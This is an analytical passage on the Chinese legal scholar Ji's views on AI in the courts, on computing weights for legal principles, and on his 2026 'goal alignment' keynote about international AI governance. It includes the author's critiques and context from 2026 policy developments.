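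Ji also chairs the computational-law branch of the China Computer Federation, a learned society for computer scientists. Computational law uses computing methods to study law, and also studies legal rules that programmers write into software. The branch can introduce lawyers to programmers, but its advice does not bind courts or companies.

The third post is in local government. In 2019 China's science ministry approved Shanghai as a pilot zone for AI, where officials try out policies that other cities may later copy. Ji's faculty profile lists him as a consultant to the zone's expert advisory committee. At the 2020 ceremony he thanked the committee for supporting the new centre.

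The UNU Global AI Network, which the United Nations University launched in Macau in April 2024, has the widest reach. The university's 2026 brochure, *Global AI Network*, lists 131 members in 37 countries, 71% of them from the Global South. Ji co-chairs the board, which the brochure calls an advisory board, with Vivian Ogochukwu Nwaocha of the National Open University of Nigeria, according to the university's *UNU Global AI Network Board Members*.

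According to United Nations University's *UNU Global AI Network*, the network's members share research, train people and advise on policy. They pledge to follow the principles in UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, and those that join from 2026 pay a fee. The network does not license or inspect AI systems.

### AI in the courts

Ji edited *Legal Changes in the AI Era* (2020) and wrote *The Order of the Metaverse* (2023), on virtual people and crypto assets. In 2024 he edited *Computational Law and Data Ethics*, which covers the field of his computing post, and *Information and Legal Reasoning in AIoT*, which is about AI combined with networks of everyday devices that collect data. His own position is easier to follow in his articles, since three of these four books are edited collections.

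In *The Change of Judicial Power in China*, an English article with nearly the same title as the one from 2018, Ji (2021) examined an early experiment with software for working out criminal sentences. A court in Zichuan, a district in Shandong province, began using the software in 2006. The court's president, Wang Jiandong, explained that judges in a rural, mountainous area were often poorly trained and abused their discretion. Ji agreed that this was a problem and added that corruption and inconsistent judgments had shaken public confidence.

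Ji was not surprised that China took to the idea. In his 1993 article on procedure, he had written that the imperial codes suppressed arbitrary decisions by leaving judges almost no choice of sentence, and that China's ancestors might have designed automatic sentencing software if they had had computers.

Ji's objections to the software were partly technical. He argued that it could match facts to a rule or find similar cases, but could not decide which of two valid rules should give way. It also lost the local knowledge and context that a judge uses. Chinese law suited the software poorly because statutes used "should" and "must" without a settled difference, and regulations from different levels of government often contradicted each other. Ji was happy for judges to use such programs to search and to catch omissions, but he opposed requiring judges to base their decisions on them.

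Part of Ji's argument is dated, because he was mainly describing expert systems, which apply rules that specialists have written by hand. Current language models can discuss a conflict between two rules in ordinary prose. But his argument against compulsory use does not depend on how capable the program is. If a judge must adopt the computed sentence, the defence can dispute the facts entered into the program but not the weight it gives them. The hearing cannot change that weight, just as it cannot change a result that a Party committee has settled beforehand.

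Ji (2019) took this further in *人工智能时代的法律议论* ("Legal argument in the age of artificial intelligence"). Courts adopt AI to remove the judge's personal bias, but the program fixes in advance which issues count, leaving the parties less to argue about. If nobody can see how it reaches its results, hidden bias in the program replaces the judge's. Ji calls this the paradox of algorithmic dictatorship. He proposes that legal experts supervise the systems as they learn, and that court software be built to leave room for interpretation and argument.

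In the rest of the article, Ji pursues the more ambitious goal of making legal argument itself computable, including its values. A program would record a dispute as a series of moves, such as claims, concessions, denials and rebuttals. It would also need a catalogue of the principles that lawyers appeal to. Ji reprints 64 of them from the German jurist Gerhard Struck, including the duty to hear the other side and the advice to draw lots for what cannot be divided. Since principles conflict, the program would also need a weight for each one.

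One of Ji's methods treats the principles as a network. His example has six, here called A to F. A and B are each linked only to C. C is also linked to D and E, and D, E and F are all linked to one another. Ranked by number of links, C comes first with 4, followed by D and E with 3 each, F with 2, and A and B with 1.

But a link to a well-connected principle should count for more, so the next round adds up the scores of each principle's neighbours. D now gets 4 + 3 + 2 = 9, while C gets 1 + 1 + 3 + 3 = 8. Ji writes this as P₂ = R × P₁, where P₁ lists the first scores and the matrix R has a 1 for each pair of linked principles and a 0 elsewhere. Repeating the step and dividing by the highest score each time gives weights that eventually stop changing. Ji's final table has C in third place with 0.89, but that is its second-round score (8 divided by 9). If the calculation continues until the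 weights stop changing, C, D and E tie for first place at 1.

The slip does not affect the method, but the method has a more serious problem, because a moral principle does not become more important when lawyers mention it often. Ji cites American researchers who ranked 26,681 court decisions by how later decisions cited them. Such a ranking makes sense for precedents, which gain authority when courts follow them. But Ji also suggests counting how often principles appear in judgments, the media and online debate. By that measure, the rule that nobody may judge their own case would carry the least weight in a country whose courts seldom apply it, even though people there need it most.

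### The 2026 keynote

In 2019, Ji thought software could encode a ranked set of values, at least within one legal system. By 2026, he was arguing that the world should not try to agree on one set of values for all AI.

He made the argument in a keynote at Tech Week Shanghai in May 2026. The fullest account is United Nations University's blog post of 26 May, *Why AI Governance is a Marathon*, which summarises the speech and mixes Ji's claims with the university's own background material. The post cites a *Guangzhou Daily* report of 6 May with the marathon phrase in its headline. A second Chinese report places Ji's keynote at the Global Digital Cooperation Exchange and Global Data Week. These appear to be two names for one event. GMT8 Press's *International cooperation in the field of national data launched in Shanghai* (2026) reported that the data week opened on 6 May and that Shanghai had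 launched a data-cooperation pilot with 17 tasks. Wang's *Shanghai seen playing major digital role* (2026) describes the same launch as part of Tech Week Shanghai.

Ji's starting point was that AI is developing faster than the institutions meant to govern it. The post supports this with figures it does not attribute to him, such as the $581.7 billion companies worldwide invested in AI in 2025. It also compares the European Union's strict laws, the looser American approach and China's mixture of data laws and flexible rules, and concludes that none is sufficient alone. The comparison is mostly about data, which suits a data conference, but it omits the EU's AI Act, a large gap in an account of AI governance.

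According to the post, Ji argued that the debate cannot rely only on abstract AI ethics or universal value alignment. Value alignment means making an AI system act according to human moral values. The post does not attribute the reasons to Ji by name, but they fit what he wrote in 2011 about preferring universal institutions to universal values. Moral values and political traditions differ between civilisations, so a single ethical framework would be conceptually fragile and a source of conflict between states. A principle vague enough for every government to sign, such as fairness, gives very little guidance on what a machine should do. Once someone adds the detail, other countries may see the result as foreign values built into their software.

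Ji has a similar worry about accelerationism, the ideology of rapid technological growth. In June 2026 the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century* published his contribution to a forum held in October 2025. Ji (2026) asks in its title, *加速主義:數字時代的「華盛頓共識2.0」?*, whether accelerationism is a "Washington Consensus 2.0" for the digital age. The Washington Consensus was a set of market reforms that lenders based in Washington urged on developing countries. The comparison suggests that accelerationism is also a doctrine from one place, promoted as the only sensible policy for everyone.

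The keynote proposed "goal alignment" instead of value alignment, which means making AI systems predictable, auditable, controllable and safe without first agreeing on one system of ethics. AI researchers do not usually separate the terms this way, and many consider making a system pursue its intended goals to be the core of alignment. If the city that wanted to demolish the family's restaurant used AI to choose the route of its road, goal alignment would require the system to behave as the city expects, keep records that an auditor can check, and stop when an official tells it to. A city in another country could require the same things even if it had different ideas about property.

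Ji divided the work of governance among three kinds of organisation. Governments set the legal minimum. They decide which data may cross borders, keep "negative lists" of restricted data, hold the users of algorithms to account and supervise them in real time. They also work with companies on auditing and regulatory sandboxes, where firms test products under a regulator's supervision.

Companies apply the rules when they design their systems and carry out internal audits. Ji stressed shared technical standards, such as those of the International Organization for Standardization and the American standards institute NIST, because firms and regulators in different countries can rely on them even if their political systems differ. International organisations make national rules compatible, for example by arranging certificates that several countries accept. Universities help train people for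 all this work.

The scheme resembles how Chinese writers describe their own country's system. In *人工智能的四个"时代之问",中国如何作答* ("How China answers four 'questions of the age' about AI"; Shangguan News, 2026), an associate professor of law at Tongji University in Shanghai describes a system in which the government leads, companies regulate themselves, industry bodies set standards, and the public supervises and gives feedback. But in the summary of Ji's framework, the people affected by AI decisions have no role of their own, so an auditor could confirm that the road-planning system worked as intended without anyone asking the family about their restaurant. This gap is surprising because Ji's theory of procedure starts from hearing both sides.

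Ji called governance a marathon because institutions take a long time to adapt to new technology. The legal and corporate systems that followed the Industrial Revolution took decades to settle, and he expects the governance of superintelligence to require similar experimentation and negotiation. He therefore opposes relying on short political cycles and isolated national rules. But institutions that develop this slowly may come too late to prevent serious harm. Britain had cotton mills for about half a century before Parliament created factory inspectors in 1833, and children worked in the mills throughout that time. If AI develops as quickly as Ji believes, governments will also need emergency measures long before lasting institutions are ready.

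### Who chooses the goals

The summary of the keynote does not address an obvious objection to goal alignment, which is that predictability and control are themselves values and someone must still choose the goals. The road-planning system might minimise cost, travel time or the number of families who lose their homes, and be equally predictable and auditable in each case. It could also be perfectly controllable and still be used to route the road through the homes of the mayor's critics.

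"Controllable" is an especially ambiguous term. Rebecca Arcesati points out in *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* (2026), a forum of China specialists, that control in Chinese AI policy may refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Two governments could therefore agree that AI must be controllable when one means that engineers can shut a system down and the other means that it never criticises the government.

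Ji gives part of an answer in his 2019 article, where he adopts eight standards for good law from the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller, including that rules should be public, clear, stable and possible to obey. He openly treats them as moral standards and says that their highest aim is to exclude arbitrary will. On this view, predictability and auditability are modest values that people can share even if they disagree about religion or property, because almost everybody wants protection from other people's whims.

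This is a good reason to start with such values, and it makes Ji's position more plausible than a claim to do without values. But it doesn't settle what the road-planning system's goal should be. Under Ji's theory of procedure, that decision would call for a fair hearing and a court, both of which the three-part framework leaves out. Fuller's last standard also requires the government to obey its own rules, and a government that wants controllable AI may not want to be bound in this way.

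In China, Gan and Peng (2026) defend the aim that Ji doubts. In *The goal of AI value alignment*, published about a week before the keynote, they argue that AI should follow the consensus values of all humanity above those of individual users or communities. Ji's own UN network leans the same way, since its members pledge to follow UNESCO's principles. All 193 UNESCO member states adopted the recommendation on these principles in 2021, so governments can agree on an ethical text. But the text rules out using AI for mass surveillance, and those governments disagree about what that covers. Their disagreement supports Ji's doubt about turning a shared text into instructions for a machine. Goal alignment could face the same problem, because states can disagree just as easily about what counts as safe.

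### International coordination after July 2026

In July 2026, two months after the keynote, the World AI Cooperation Organization was founded in Shanghai, Ji's home city. Xi Jinping gave the main speech at a World AI Conference held around the same time. Xi warned that AI should not erode the diversity of civilisations, a theme close to Ji's. The Tsinghua University policy scholar Xue Lan (2026), in *人工智能全球治理的现状与机遇* ("Global AI governance: current state and opportunities"), wrote that global AI governance had moved that year from forming consensus to building institutions.

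The organisation's stated aims match part of what Ji called for. The Tongji scholar in Shangguan News names its two pillars as development cooperation and governance coordination. But the practical commitments in the same article are China's offers of training, weather-warning systems and centres for applying AI. These help countries use AI, which is a different task from getting their regulators to accept one another's safety certificates.

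The coordination Ji wants also depends on which countries join. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing in the same forum as Arcesati, sees the organisation as a deliberate counterweight to Western-led bodies and a way to draw developing countries towards Chinese technology. She thinks this attempt is more attractive than most of China's earlier ones, but wants to see a broader range of countries sign up before she believes it is making progress. If the United States and its allies stay out, companies that sell AI worldwide could face two sets of international standards, the kind of fragmentation Ji's proposal was meant to reduce.
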